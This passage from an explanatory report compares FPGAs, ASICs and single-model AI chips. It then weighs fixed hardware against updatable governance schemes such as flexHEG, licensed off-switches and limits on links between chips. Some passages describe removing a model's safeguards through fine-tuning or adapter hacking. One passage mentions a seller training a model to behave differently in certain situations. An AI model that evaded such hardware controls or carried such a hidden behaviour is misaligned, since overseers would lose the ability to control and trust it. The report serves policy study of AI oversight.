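These ratios are averages, and among circuits that used only tables and flip-flops, the area ratio ranged from 17 to 54. The delay ratios are for the fastest FPGAs on sale. Manufacturers test each FPGA and sell the faster ones at a higher grade, whereas ASIC designers have to plan for the slowest chip the factory might produce. With the slowest grade of FPGA, which Kuon and Rose think may be the fairer comparison, the delay ratio in the first row rises from 3.4 to 4.6. They also tried to compare idle power, but the ratio was 87 under typical conditions and 5.4 under the worst, and they drew no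 conclusion from it.

The large area comes mostly from the switches and the memory that sets them. In a similar FPGA that Kuon and Rose modelled, the tables and flip-flops took up 3.4% of the area of their cluster and the wiring around it. An ASIC needs circuitry comparable to that 3.4% but almost none of the rest, so it would be about 29 times smaller (100 ÷ 3.4), close to the measured average of 35.

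Built-in multipliers and memories narrow the gap because they are ordinary fixed circuits inside a reprogrammable chip. Kuon and Rose estimate that a design using everything on the Stratix II would be only 4.7 times larger than an ASIC. They assume that the tables are 35 times larger than the equivalent ASIC circuit, the large memories are the same size and the other blocks are twice as large. But few designs need tables, multipliers and memories in the proportions the manufacturer chose, and the owner pays for any that stay idle.

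The finished blocks improve speed much less, because signals still have to reach them through the switches. According to *Pipeline Stage Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations* (2025), signals on an FPGA often spend two to five times as long in the wiring as in the logic.

More recent figures for neural networks are lower. Sudarshan and colleagues use ratios from an earlier study, in which an FPGA on a 10-nanometre process needs 4 times the area and 3 times the power of an ASIC at equal speed. For image processing the ratios are 7.42 and 1.25, and for cryptography the two kinds of chip are equal. The ASICs in that study had fixed circuits but were still programmable to some degree. A chip like HC1, which also gives up programmability, should have a larger advantage over an FPGA than the factor of 4 suggests.

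Reusing an FPGA can make up for its larger chip. Sudarshan and colleagues estimate the carbon emitted in making and running FPGAs and ASICs. For a single neural-network application, the FPGA's footprint is 164% larger than the ASIC's. For five applications in succession, it is 46% smaller, because each new application needs a new ASIC while the FPGA stays in service. The FPGA's footprint grows only from 2.64 times that of a single-application ASIC to 2.7 times between the first application and the fifth, so nearly all of it comes from manufacture. From the third application on, the FPGA has the smaller total footprint. That favours FPGAs for work that changes often, provided that one FPGA can do the same work as one ASIC, which is not true for a large language model.

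### A language model on an FPGA

Companies were running neural networks on FPGAs before language models became a large business. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Microsoft's Project Brainwave, which used FPGAs for Bing search and the Azure cloud. Most published FPGA designs for language models are research projects that run on a single card.

*SwiftKV* (2026) describes one of the faster designs, which runs Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model with 7 billion weights, at 81.5 tokens a second on an AMD Alveo U55C card. The chip and its memory together draw 33.8 watts, including about 15.5 for the memory. In the paper's comparison with two earlier designs on similar cards, FlightLLM reaches 55 tokens a second at 45 watts and EdgeLLM reaches 69.4 at 56.8 watts.

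These designs keep the model's weights in memory, not in the FPGA's logic. The bitstream sets up an engine for multiplication and addition, which fetches the weights for every token. At four bits each, 7 billion weights take up 3.5 gigabytes. The card's memory delivers 460 gigabytes a second, so even a perfect engine could produce at most about 131 tokens a second for one user. The owner can change the model by writing other weights into memory, without changing the bitstream. The design in *SwiftKV* runs a second model, ChatGLM-6B, at 96.3 tokens a second. An FPGA used this way hardly limits which models a machine can run any more than a GPU does.

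The card does compare well with a fixed chip on energy. At 33.8 watts and 81.5 tokens a second, it uses 0.41 joules per token. Li's estimates for a fixed chip and the laptop processor beside it work out to 0.35 to 1.2 joules per token for a model of the same size. The comparison somewhat favors the FPGA, because its figure leaves out the computer that holds the card. Still, the FPGA is within Li's range even though it fetches every weight, while Li's chip would have the weights built in. But if Taalas's figure of 17,000 tokens a second is right, HC1 is about 200 times as fast as the card, with a slightly larger model.

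FPGAs tend to be slower than GPUs but use less energy. *Cruella* (2026) compares an FPGA board with an Nvidia A40, a GPU from 2020, using weights of the same size on both. The GPU draws 4.7 times as much power on average and uses 1.75 times as much energy per token, which implies that it generates tokens about 2.7 times as fast. A newer GPU might well remove the FPGA's energy advantage. FlightLLM was also compared with older GPUs. The survey that describes Brainwave credits FlightLLM with six times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia V100S and, on a newer FPGA, 1.2 times the speed of an A100. Those results are for one conversation at a time, so the GPUs could not use each fetch of the weights to serve many users.

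A better reason to choose an FPGA is that engineers can build a circuit for a new kind of model without waiting for a new chip. Some recent models use methods such as Gated DeltaNet to replace part of the KV cache, which grows with the text, with a record of fixed size. A GPU serving one user moves this record in and out of memory for every token, but the record is small enough to stay inside an FPGA. *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) reports a design that keeps the record on the chip, with 4.5 times lower delay and more than 60 times the energy efficiency of a GPU, at under 10 watts. The design covers only Gated DeltaNet layers. A whole model has other layers too, including some with an ordinary KV cache, so the energy advantage would be smaller in a complete system.

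### Wiring the weights into an FPGA

Putting the weights into an FPGA's lookup tables might produce a single-model chip that is still replaceable. Li's FPGA test, the closest thing to an attempt, used a Zynq-7020, a modest FPGA with 53,200 lookup tables.

Li first built one unit of a network, with 64 multiplications side by side. It took 1,425 lookup tables with ordinary multipliers and 788 with fixed weights, a 1.81-fold reduction. The number of flip-flops fell much further, from 644 to 31. The number of tables did not fall more partly because an FPGA's tables are all the same size. Most of the functions in the fixed version had only three or four inputs, so they left part of each six-input table unused. A custom chip would use smaller gates for these functions, and Li is right to expect a greater reduction there.

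When every multiplication had its own circuit, the whole network of 16,384 weights needed 170,502 lookup tables, or 321% of what the chip has. The ordinary version did fit. Li describes it as keeping its weights in the FPGA's memory blocks, but the results list no memory blocks in use. The software may have stored the weights in lookup tables instead, since at four bits each they total 65,536 bits, which would fit into 1,024 six-input tables. Either way, storing a weight took far less room than giving it a multiplier.

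The test also shows how far a real language model is from fitting. The fixed version used about 10.4 tables per weight. A model with 1.1 billion weights would then need

1.1 × 10⁹ × 10.4 ≈ 11.4 billion tables

and 11.4 billion divided by 53,200 is about 215,000 chips. Li puts the requirement at "approximately 16×" the logic of one Zynq-7020 and says that this agrees with the area calculated for the custom chip. Sixteen of these FPGAs would have room for about 82,000 weights. Even with ten million tables on each chip, about the size of the largest FPGAs, the model would need more than a thousand of them.

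The test supports Li's claim that a fixed multiplier is smaller than a general one, but counts against the claim that a chip of ordinary size could hold a fixed multiplier for every weight. It gives no evidence about energy. Li points out that an FPGA uses most of its power on its wiring and configuration memory, which a custom chip would not have.

### FPGAs that accept one configuration

Some FPGAs can be configured only once. Instead of switches controlled by memory bits, they have antifuses, which are thin layers of insulation between two wires. A programming device sends a higher-voltage pulse than the chip normally uses through the antifuses that the circuit needs. The pulse turns the insulation into a connection that no later command can undo. The circuit survives when the power goes off, so the chip needs no bitstream at start-up.

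A one-time-programmable FPGA gives a small buyer fixed hardware without paying for its own set of masks. The manufacturer makes the same blank chip for everyone and spreads the cost of the masks over all its customers. Li estimates that design and masks for an ASIC in a 28-nanometre process cost $2–3 million, which would add $20,000 to $30,000 to the price of each chip for a buyer who wanted only 100. The FPGA buyer still has to pay for the design of the circuit, and the chip is larger and slower than an ASIC.

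A buyer can make a controller permanent in this way, or a filter that checks messages against a set of rules. A language model is much too large, as it is for an ordinary FPGA. The one-time circuit could still be an engine that fetches weights from external memory, but then only the engine would be permanent, and anyone who could write to the memory could change the model. Making the model permanent as well would require a read-only memory that nobody could replace.

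### Fixing the architecture but not the weights

A custom chip can also be partly reprogrammable. Li suggests wiring in the feed-forward layers, which hold 60–70% of a typical model's weights, and keeping the other weights in SRAM so that the owner can adjust the model for a new task. Li expects such a chip to retain 70–80% of the energy savings but does not show where this figure comes from. A more reprogrammable design keeps all the weights in writable memory and fixes only the order and size of the operations.

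*Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (Kamal and Pedram, 2026) gives an unusually direct estimate of the overhead of making weights programmable, because it compares the same circuits with fixed and with programmable weights. The proposed chip would generate very small images, such as handwritten digits of 8 by 8 pixels. It would run at about 4 degrees above absolute zero, with superconducting switches called Josephson junctions instead of transistors.

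The chip represents a number by the proportion of ones in a stream of bits. To mix two streams in the proportions 1/4 and 3/4, it takes a bit from the first stream a quarter of the time and from the second otherwise. At each clock tick, the chip draws a random number from 0 to 255 and takes the bit from the first stream if the number is below a threshold, which sets that stream's weight. If the threshold is always 64, the circuit only has to check whether the random number's two highest binary digits are both 0. If the owner can change the threshold, the chip must store it and compare all eight digits of the random number with it.

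With programmable weights, the logic of the smaller network grows from 0.50 million junctions to 3.4 million, a factor of 6.8. The logic of the larger design, a chain of four networks that draws digits, grows from 2.78 million to 31 million, a factor of 11. These counts exclude the memory for the weights. At 12 to 16 junctions per bit, storing the larger design's 183,000 bits would add 2.2 to 2.9 million junctions and raise its factor to about 12.

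These estimates come from design software and a cost model, and they probably exaggerate the difference for ordinary chips. Memory is scarce and expensive in superconducting circuits. The design also gives every weight its own circuit, so the programmable version used for comparison needs thousands of copies, while a silicon chip can send many weights through one multiplier. In silicon, much of the difference comes from storage. Wang and colleagues estimate that a bit of ROM takes a third of the area of a bit of SRAM, which suggests a factor closer to 3.

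Manohararajah and Thangarasa's design for their company, Exstill, would use more chip area per weight than HC1 so that the owner can load the weights. It holds 1.7 billion weights on a chip of 526 square millimetres, or 309 square millimetres per billion weights, compared with 102 for HC1. Exstill's figure overstates the area needed for the weights alone because it includes room for twelve conversations of 16,000 tokens each.

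In return, the chip would keep most of the advantages of fixed weights. The owner loads the weights once, and they stay next to the arithmetic, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from outside memory for each token. The order of operations is built into the circuit, so there are no instructions to fetch or schedule. Manohararajah and Thangarasa designed a version for Qwen3-1.7B exactly as released, which is the fairest test of these two changes. It would serve one user at 57 microseconds and 3.0 millijoules per token. They measured 2.15 milliseconds and 994 millijoules per token for one user running the same model on an Nvidia B300, so the design would be about 38 times as fast and use about 1/330 of the energy.

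Their headline figures are higher, at 110 times as fast and 690 times less energy with twelve users on each chip. For these figures, the design runs a different model, which they developed together with the circuit and held to the same quality on a measure of how well it predicts text. They estimate that better-tuned software on the GPU would roughly halve these ratios. Nobody has manufactured the chip, and the figures rest on simulations by the company that hopes to sell it. Even a chip ten times worse than simulated would save a great deal of energy without fixing any weights. Of the 2.15 milliseconds that the GPU spends on a single user's token, they attribute about 1.7 to something other than memory traffic, mostly the layers of software and programmable hardware between the model and the arithmetic. With twelve users, the conversations make up about 23 of the 25 gigabytes that the GPU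 reads at each step. The design avoids the overhead from those layers by fixing the architecture, and it avoids the reads by keeping the conversations on the chip. Neither change requires fixed weights.

HC1 has the advantage in size, holding nearly five times as many weights. But Taalas had to store them coarsely to make them fit, and Manohararajah and Thangarasa have tried to estimate how much this degraded the model. They could not measure the loss directly because the public chatbot does not show the probabilities behind its answers, so they had it continue public documents and checked how often its choice of token differed from that of the original Llama 3.1 8B. They then compared the result with 35 coarser versions of the model whose quality they knew. They estimate that HC1 needs 14.6% more bits than the original to encode the same text, give or take about two percentage points. That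 would make its 8-billion-weight model about equal to a good model with 1.7 billion weights.

The estimate comes from a competitor and measures how well a model predicts text rather than how well it performs tasks. If it is roughly correct, HC1's denser storage has added little quality beyond what a smaller chip with loadable weights could offer. Taalas's planned move to standard 4-bit weights might change this.

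A chip with a fixed architecture restricts its owner less than HC1 does, but more than a GPU or an FPGA. It cannot run a model with a different structure, and a model with hundreds of billions of weights would not fit on it. Within those limits, it will run any weights loaded onto it. If Manohararajah and Thangarasa loaded such a chip with their weights for screening prompts, the same chip could also run weights trained to do harm.

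## The case for fixed hardware as a safety restriction

With chips like HC1, a government could test a model, approve it for printing, and let people buy hardware that runs only that model.

No government, AI laboratory or major research institute appears to have proposed fixed hardware as a safety restriction. The engineers who design the chips have other aims. The security section of Li's paper, for example, is about thieves copying a company's weights. The most direct discussion is *AI baked into silicon* (2026), in which the blogger falkai considers what HC1 could mean for safety and exports. The rest of the case has to come from how the chips work and from what AI policy writers have wanted from other technology.

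Two of the possible policies listed on the website of Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, come close to building a single program into hardware. One is to tie models to hardware so that they run only on certain machines, and the other is to develop models that nobody can fine-tune, so that companies can distribute them more widely. Tying a model to a machine restricts where that model can run, but the machine can still run other models. Research institutes have also preferred to keep the chip programmable. CNAS (2024), a think tank in Washington, sketched a hardened security module for data-centre chips that could enforce different rules as needed.

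### The tested model is the deployed model

A company that runs a model on GPUs can change the model's weights at any time without changing its name. Someone who tested the model in March cannot tell from outside whether it is using the same weights in June. With mask ROM, every working chip made from one set of masks keeps the same original weights for as long as it lasts. Li lists continual learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights to new data, as a use for which fixed chips are unsuitable. This limitation helps safety testers because the original weights cannot change after the model passes their tests.

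A safety test has to cover the weights built into the chip. Taalas rounded the weights of Meta's model for its HC1 chip, so a test of the original model would not cover HC1. Testers would also need to include any adapter and the standing instructions that come with the product, since these can differ between customers.

Printing also gives a regulator a clear moment to step in, because a law could require approval before a company orders its masks. The essay by falkai argues that thorough testing before manufacture becomes crucial, since the maker cannot correct the chips afterwards, and warns that today's tests are far from comprehensive. Any flaw that the testers miss would remain in the chip for as long as it is used.

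### Weights that nobody can retrain

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples. If those examples show it complying with dangerous requests, it can stop refusing them. The owner of a single-model chip cannot fine-tune the weights in the metal. In most other respects, falkai considers such a chip similar to a published model, because its maker cannot see how people use it or withdraw their access.

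HC1 weakens this argument because it accepts adapters. In falkai's view, hacking the adapter memory to remove a model's safeguards would be harder than fine-tuning a published model, but a group with enough resources could do it, and the method would then spread. If Taalas lets customers load their own adapters, customers may be able to remove the safeguards without hacking anything. A chip meant as a restriction would need to have no adapter memory, or have its adapter printed along with the weights. Customers would then lose their main way of adapting the model to their work.

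Such a chip would be close to the model on Clark's list that nobody can fine-tune, but it would protect only the copy in the chip. Meta has published the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, so someone who wants a version without safeguards can download them and fine-tune the model on a GPU. The argument works only for a model whose developer keeps the weights secret.

### A chip that cannot train

To train a model, a computer runs it on an example, measures the error, works out how much each weight contributed and changes the weights slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. A chip with its weights fixed in metal cannot change them, and it has nowhere to store another model's billions of weights.

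Fixed hardware would be useful because many proposals for controlling AI focus on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the number of calculations in a training run. Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking AI chips and checking what their owners do with them. Checking how chips are used is hard when they are programmable. As Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* points out, a registry can show that a company owns many chips, but not whether they are spread over many small projects or working together on one large model. The article proposes that owners register their training runs in advance.

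Inspectors would not need such declarations for single-model chips. Once they had confirmed that a chip was of this kind, they would know that it was not training anything. If a country had 900,000 single-model chips and 100,000 GPUs, inspectors could concentrate on the GPUs.

The chips could still help with training indirectly. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. At the speed Taalas reports, one HC1 could generate about 1.5 billion tokens a day (17,000 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds), and GPUs elsewhere could be used to train a model on them. A country could also move its everyday AI work to single-model chips and free its GPUs for training. falkai raises this possibility for China, which might be able to make such chips because they do not need the newest manufacturing process, but concludes that it would probably be a poor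 use of factories, since new frontier models appear about every six months and flexible chips would stay useful for longer.

### Copies that can be counted

A published model can be on a million computers within days, and nobody knows how many copies exist. By contrast, falkai points out that anyone who wants to misuse a model on a chip needs to get a physical chip, and someone who already has one cannot simply send a copy.

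A count of single-model chips is also more informative than a count of GPUs. A thousand chips as fast as HC1 can generate at most 17 million tokens a second, all from a known model. A thousand GPUs also have a maximum number of calculations per second, but one can't tell from the count which models they are running, or whether they are running models at all.

But governments do not always know where chips are, even when they try to control them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports an American bill to require location checks on AI chips, cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. Single-model chips would probably be cheaper and more numerous, and those in consumer products would be harder to track. The better argument for single-model chips is that a lost one would do less damage. A smuggled GPU can run or help train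 whatever model its new owner wants, while a smuggled single-model chip can run only one model, which the authorities have already tested.

The potential damage depends on the model. The cheapest chips would spread most widely, and falkai expects their models to be too weak to give meaningful help to someone making a dangerous pathogen. falkai worries more about disinformation, because it does not require a very capable model. Someone could buy a few thousand cheap devices, get around their safeguards and have the equivalent of a data centre for writing propaganda. Counting would help against this only if someone noticed one buyer collecting thousands of devices sold for other purposes.

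### Exporting one model

A country that wants advanced AI from abroad can currently pay for online access, which the supplier can cut off. It can instead buy programmable chips such as GPUs, but then it can run models that the seller's government would not want it to have. In a postscript to the essay, falkai suggests that single-model chips could avoid both problems.

| What the country buys | Can the supplier cut off the model? | Can the buyer run other models on it? |
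|---|---|---|
| Online access | Yes | No |
| Programmable chips | Not if the buyer has the weights | Yes |
| Single-model chips | No | No |

In the essay's example, a country buys a million chips with a built-in language model adapted to its society, culture and language. The country can use them for public administration and health care without depending on a foreign service, but it cannot run other models on them, such as ones built for military purposes. The chips would soon be too old for leading research, though they could still do routine office work.

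The adaptation could be affordable for a run of a million chips. Liu and colleagues estimate that the masks for a new model would cost $37 million, or about $37 per chip.

The seller would get less protection than the example suggests. A model that can summarise hospital records can also summarise intelligence reports, so the buyer could use it for military work even if the sale excluded military models. The restriction also applies only to the chips in the sale, so a buyer that already owns GPUs can keep using them. The seller would need to be sure that the chips it sold could not run anything else. The buyer would take a risk too, by running public services on a model that a foreign company trained and that its own engineers could not correct. It would need to trust that the seller had not trained the model to behave differently in certain situations.

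### Old processors for nuclear inspections

Arms-control researchers have spent decades on a similar problem, in which two parties must trust the same device. If two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, an inspector has to confirm that the object in a container is a real warhead. Its radiation would show this, but a full measurement would also reveal secrets of its design. Researchers therefore want a machine that measures the radiation and displays only "pass" or "fail". The host country must trust the machine not to leak the measurement, and the inspector must trust that the result is genuine. Princeton Engineering (2019) reports that a country that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the inspection can make the machine always display "pass".

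Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, argue that modern electronics are too complex for either side in a weapons inspection to check. After about thirty years of research, no machine for taking these radiation measurements had won the trust of both sides. Their earlier prototype ran Linux on a modern processor, and parts of its design were proprietary. They based the next one on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s with a 6502 processor.

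The 6502, a processor designed in the 1970s, has only 4,237 transistors, so hiding a second function in it would be extremely difficult. Its designers could not have known that it would be used to inspect warheads, which makes a secret switch for that purpose implausible. Enthusiasts have also photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser doubt that any other processor is better understood at this level.

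The prototype compares an object's gamma radiation with a stored measurement of a genuine item, called the template. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. Then it calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

where Mᵢ is the count in group i of the new measurement, Tᵢ is the count in the template, and the sum runs over all 12 groups. If the template has 400 counts in a group and the new measurement has 380, that group adds 20² ÷ 400 = 1. If the new measurement has 600, the group adds 100. A large total means that the objects differ.

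Kütt and Glaser tested the machine with a cobalt source as the genuine item and the same source with weak caesium nearby as the false one. They measured each 150 times. Every result for the genuine item was clearly below those for the false one, with a provisional limit of 100 between them. The program took up about 4,000 bytes and needed less than 1,500 bytes of further memory. The test was a proof of concept with laboratory sources and did not show that two governments would accept the machine.

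The 6502 is a general-purpose processor, and the prototype loads its program from a floppy disk. Both sides could trust the processor because it is small, old and thoroughly studied, which is not the reason for trusting a single-model chip. However, Kütt and Glaser suggest a more fixed version, a single-purpose computer with its program in ROM. They are also looking into punched cards, which would let an inspector see the program directly.

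### Hardwired protection in nuclear plants

Regulators have asked for fixed circuits before, in nuclear power stations. Between 2008 and 2012, the French companies EDF and AREVA sought British approval for a reactor called the EPR. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, describes the result in *ONR's Regulatory influence on the EPR Design in the UK* (2024). In the original design, all the systems that controlled the reactor and shut it down in an emergency ran on software. They used two kinds of technology, but one company had originally developed both.

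ONR worried that both systems might contain the same bug. If failures are independent, a system that fails in one emergency out of 10,000 and another that fails in one out of 1,000 should fail together in only one out of 10 million. But a shared bug could disable both at once, and such bugs can stay hidden for years until an unusual combination of events triggers them. The Finnish and French regulators had the same concern, and the three regulators published a joint statement.

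ONR suggested a backup without any software. EDF and AREVA then added the Non-Computerised Safety System, described in their safety report, the *PCSR* (2012). If every computerised control fails, this system can shut down the reactor and the turbine, start some of the emergency equipment and let operators bring the plant to a stable state by hand. It has four separate divisions, each with its own power supply, which exchange signals over dedicated wires and vote on whether to act. Up to the voting stage, a signal that loses power counts as a vote to act, so a broken wire does not block a warning. During normal operation, the system sends information to the main computers over a one-way link.

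The backup supplemented the computers. According to ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), EDF and AREVA also reduced the reliability they claimed for the computerised systems. Hinkley Point C in England and Olkiluoto 3 in Finland both have a hardwired backup, while Flamanville 3 in France, which was further along in its design, duplicated some functions between its two computer systems instead. The backup at Hinkley Point C needed substantial design and testing, as well as more space and cooling.

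ONR later saw another benefit in the system, that a hacker cannot change a circuit that has no software, and thought this alone would now be a compelling reason to have it. The same applies to the weights in a single-model chip. Someone who breaks into a server over the internet can replace the weights on a GPU, but not those in the metal of an HC1.

Other plants use FPGAs for protection. VTT, a Finnish research centre, explained in 2012 that the industry wanted to replace ageing equipment and considered software on microprocessors too complex to evaluate for safety. An FPGA can do the job without an operating system. In *Development, Application and Licensing of FPGA Based Safety Systems*, Tuite and Carvajal describe a platform from the American company Westinghouse that monitors core cooling at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas and provides a separate backup for starting safety equipment at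 Sanmen and Haiyang in China. Paragon, another supplier, combines two kinds of FPGA in a system that the American regulator approved in 2017. One kind keeps its configuration in rewritable SRAM, and the other uses flash memory or can be programmed only once. Paragon combines them to avoid shared faults, so even here permanence was not the main reason for the choice.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Review Guidelines for Field-Programmable Gate Arrays in Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared in 2010, calls it a common misunderstanding that FPGAs are inherently safer than microprocessors. Engineers write FPGA designs much as they write software and can make the same mistakes. In some projects, design tools removed backup circuits while optimizing the design. Engineers usually cannot test even a fairly simple FPGA completely. A circuit with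 64 inputs has 2⁶⁴ possible input combinations. Even if the circuit had no memory of earlier inputs, testing every combination at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

### A function small enough to specify

In both precedents, engineers could specify the right answer. A reactor must shut down when certain measurements pass set limits. For a given template and measurement, χ² has one correct value, and the two governments only have to agree on the limit. When inspectors could not test every input, they could still compare the design with its specification.

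A language model has no such specification. No formula determines whether an answer to a given question is safe. The number of possible questions is also much larger. With the 32,000-token vocabulary in Li's example, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts, and real prompts can have thousands of tokens. No one could check HC1's hardware as thoroughly as enthusiasts have checked the 6502, since it has more than 12 million times as many transistors. Even at 3 bits each, its 8 billion weights would take up 3 billion bytes, compared with 4,000 bytes for the warhead program.

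The comparison partly holds for a single-model chip, because "this chip contains the weights we tested" is an exact statement. An inspector with access to the approved weights would know what counts as a match, although checking for one inside a finished chip is a separate problem. The precedents therefore support using fixed hardware to establish which model is running, but not the further claim that a model is safe because it is fixed.

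The nuclear backup also more closely resembles a different use of fixed hardware, in which a small permanent circuit controls a large programmable one. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this for AI chips. A chip would contain many blocks that each need a regular licence to keep working. For each licence, the chip would draw a random 128-bit number, and the licensing authority would sign it with a secret key. The chip would check the signature against a matching public key in mask ROM. Old licences would be useless because, even after tens of trillions of licences, the chance that a new number would match an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. Engineers can specify exactly what makes a signature valid, which they cannot do for the safety of a model's answer. The chip could still run any model, and the authority could stop issuing licences if a model turned out to be dangerous.

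## The case for restrictions that can be updated

Researchers who want to restrict AI through hardware have mostly proposed leaving the chip programmable and adding a protected component that controls which computations the chip may run. The owner can use the same chip for new models, and the authorities can change the rules as they learn more about the risks.

The most developed version of an updatable restriction is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Memo* (2024), a short paper that invited engineers to build it, sets two requirements. Nobody should be able to get around the check without permanently disabling the chip, and the people who make the rules must be able to change them "without retooling the hardware". A single-model chip does not meet the second requirement, because changing what it runs means making new chips.

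### A processor that checks the chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, describe how flexHEG would work. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a small secure processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could read, block, encrypt or sign it. Ideally, the processor would also have access to the chip's instructions, snapshots of its memory and measures of its activity. But a GPU is complicated and its maker keeps parts of the design secret, so outsiders may not trust the data it reports about itself. The secure processor could instead rely on just the traffic it handles and its own clock.

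An interlock lets the GPU carry out only the instructions that the secure processor has approved. Suppose a rule limits training runs to 10²⁵ operations. Whenever a group of chips passes on an intermediate result, the secure processors attach a signed receipt recording how many operations went into it. If one result took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and another took 5 × 10²⁴, combining them gives 9 × 10²⁴, which the rule allows. Adding a third result that took 2 × 10²⁴ would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the secure processor would block that step. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the receipts must also record where the operations came from. If the first two results both build on the same earlier calculation, adding their totals would count that calculation twice.

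The chip can enforce such a rule without reporting anything. If a regulator wants proof, the secure processors can reduce their records to a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations", which reveals little about how the developer trained it.

The same equipment could make a GPU behave much like a single-model chip. The secure processor could block any large model that lacks a signed record of having passed certain tests. A developer could also encrypt a model so that only particular chips can decrypt it, and only with its safeguards in place. A foreign buyer could then run an approved model privately on its own hardware, as in falkai's export example, but the authorities could later approve a better model for the same chips. The rule would have to list the models that may run, because changing a single weight gives a model a different digital fingerprint, which would make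 a list of forbidden models easy to evade.

To use these rules across many chips, the secure processors need to encrypt the traffic between them. Petrie and colleagues estimate what this would cost on an H100, which can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, at about 60 operations per byte:

900 × 10⁹ × 60 = 5.4 × 10¹³ operations per second

An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so encryption would need about 3% of its capacity. This estimate is rough, and the figure of 60 comes from Wikipedia and the chatbot Claude. The H100 already has special circuits that encrypt some of its traffic, and more of them could do this encryption instead.

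If sensors detect someone breaking into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. It can also blow many tiny fuses in the GPU so that it never works again. In the 2025 version, this circuit has no connection to the secure processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

### Changing the rules

To change a rule, the authorities write new firmware (the basic software that the secure processor runs) and sign it with their secret keys. The processor accepts the new version only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it, for example three out of five governments. An update can also change who these parties are and how many must sign.

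An owner who dislikes a new rule might not install it. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest licences that expire, perhaps every three months. Each licence states the oldest version of the firmware that may still run. If a chip has version 4 and its next licence requires version 5, the chip stops working until the owner installs version 5. Licences and updates can arrive by any route, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

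The length of the licence determines how quickly a new rule takes effect. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore the rule for up to three months. Weekly licences would reduce the delay to a week but make more work for operators, unless the licences arrived automatically over a one-way data link.

David Dalrymple, who devised flexHEG, originally wanted a chip that could enforce every rule by itself, so that no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. By 2025, he and his co-authors had concluded that early versions probably could not do this. A chip cannot detect malicious intent. For example, searching a computer system for security holes takes the same calculation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Nobody could be sure that a new device was flawless either, so inspectors would need to visit the chips occasionally. To find them, they would need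 a register of owners and locations.

### Limiting the connections between chips

A simpler restriction limits how fast chips can exchange data, without examining the computation. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a "Fixed Set". Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chips would exchange data at high speed only within a group authorised in advance, and much more slowly with any chip outside it. A related proposal, from a US Commerce Department request for comment, would limit outside connections to less than 1 gigabyte a second.

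This would slow down large training runs because the chips have to keep sharing their changes to the weights. For a model with 14 gigabytes of weights, a full exchange takes about 0.016 seconds at 900 gigabytes a second but 14 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second. If the chips exchange data after every step, a large cluster assembled from many small groups would spend most of its time waiting.

But developers have found ways to exchange data less often. Ansari gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a training run that synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. A connection of 1 gigabyte a second can carry 2,280 gigabytes in that time, more than a hundred times the 20 gigabytes in a model with 10 billion 16-bit weights. Start-ups had already trained models of that size across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced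 training, but they make the Fixed Set look less useful than it did in 2024. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues still recommend working on the Fixed Set alongside flexHEG in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), although Ansari quotes them as doubting its long-term value. Ansari also found no published analysis of which speed limit would prevent frontier training without hindering legitimate scientific computing.

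The Fixed Set would do little to limit the use of models that have already been trained. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and an authorised group of chips can run any model that fits in its memory. A single-model chip can run only the model built into it.

The American government has considered a similar restriction on exports. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, citing Reuters, describes a draft rule under which even shipments of fewer than 1,000 chips might need a licence. A seller could avoid needing one only if the manufacturer monitored the chips and prevented the buyer from linking them into clusters.

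### What engineers could build

*Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) proposes a security module that would stop a data-centre chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a valid licence. CNAS noted that much of the technology was already in use, for example in iPhones, whose hardware stops people from installing unauthorised apps. The difficult part was protecting the module from a well-funded owner with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could do this in 18 months to four years. In the meantime, they could add simple licences to exported chips through firmware updates, and then make chips that show visible signs of tampering.

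More than two years later, most of this had still only been proposed. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms and rated how close each was to use. The table gives some examples.

| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | Software that checks a chip's location, a register of chips, limits on cluster size outside the chip |
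| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip, flexHEG, off-switches that require a licence |
| Speculative | Limits on connections built into the chip, training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

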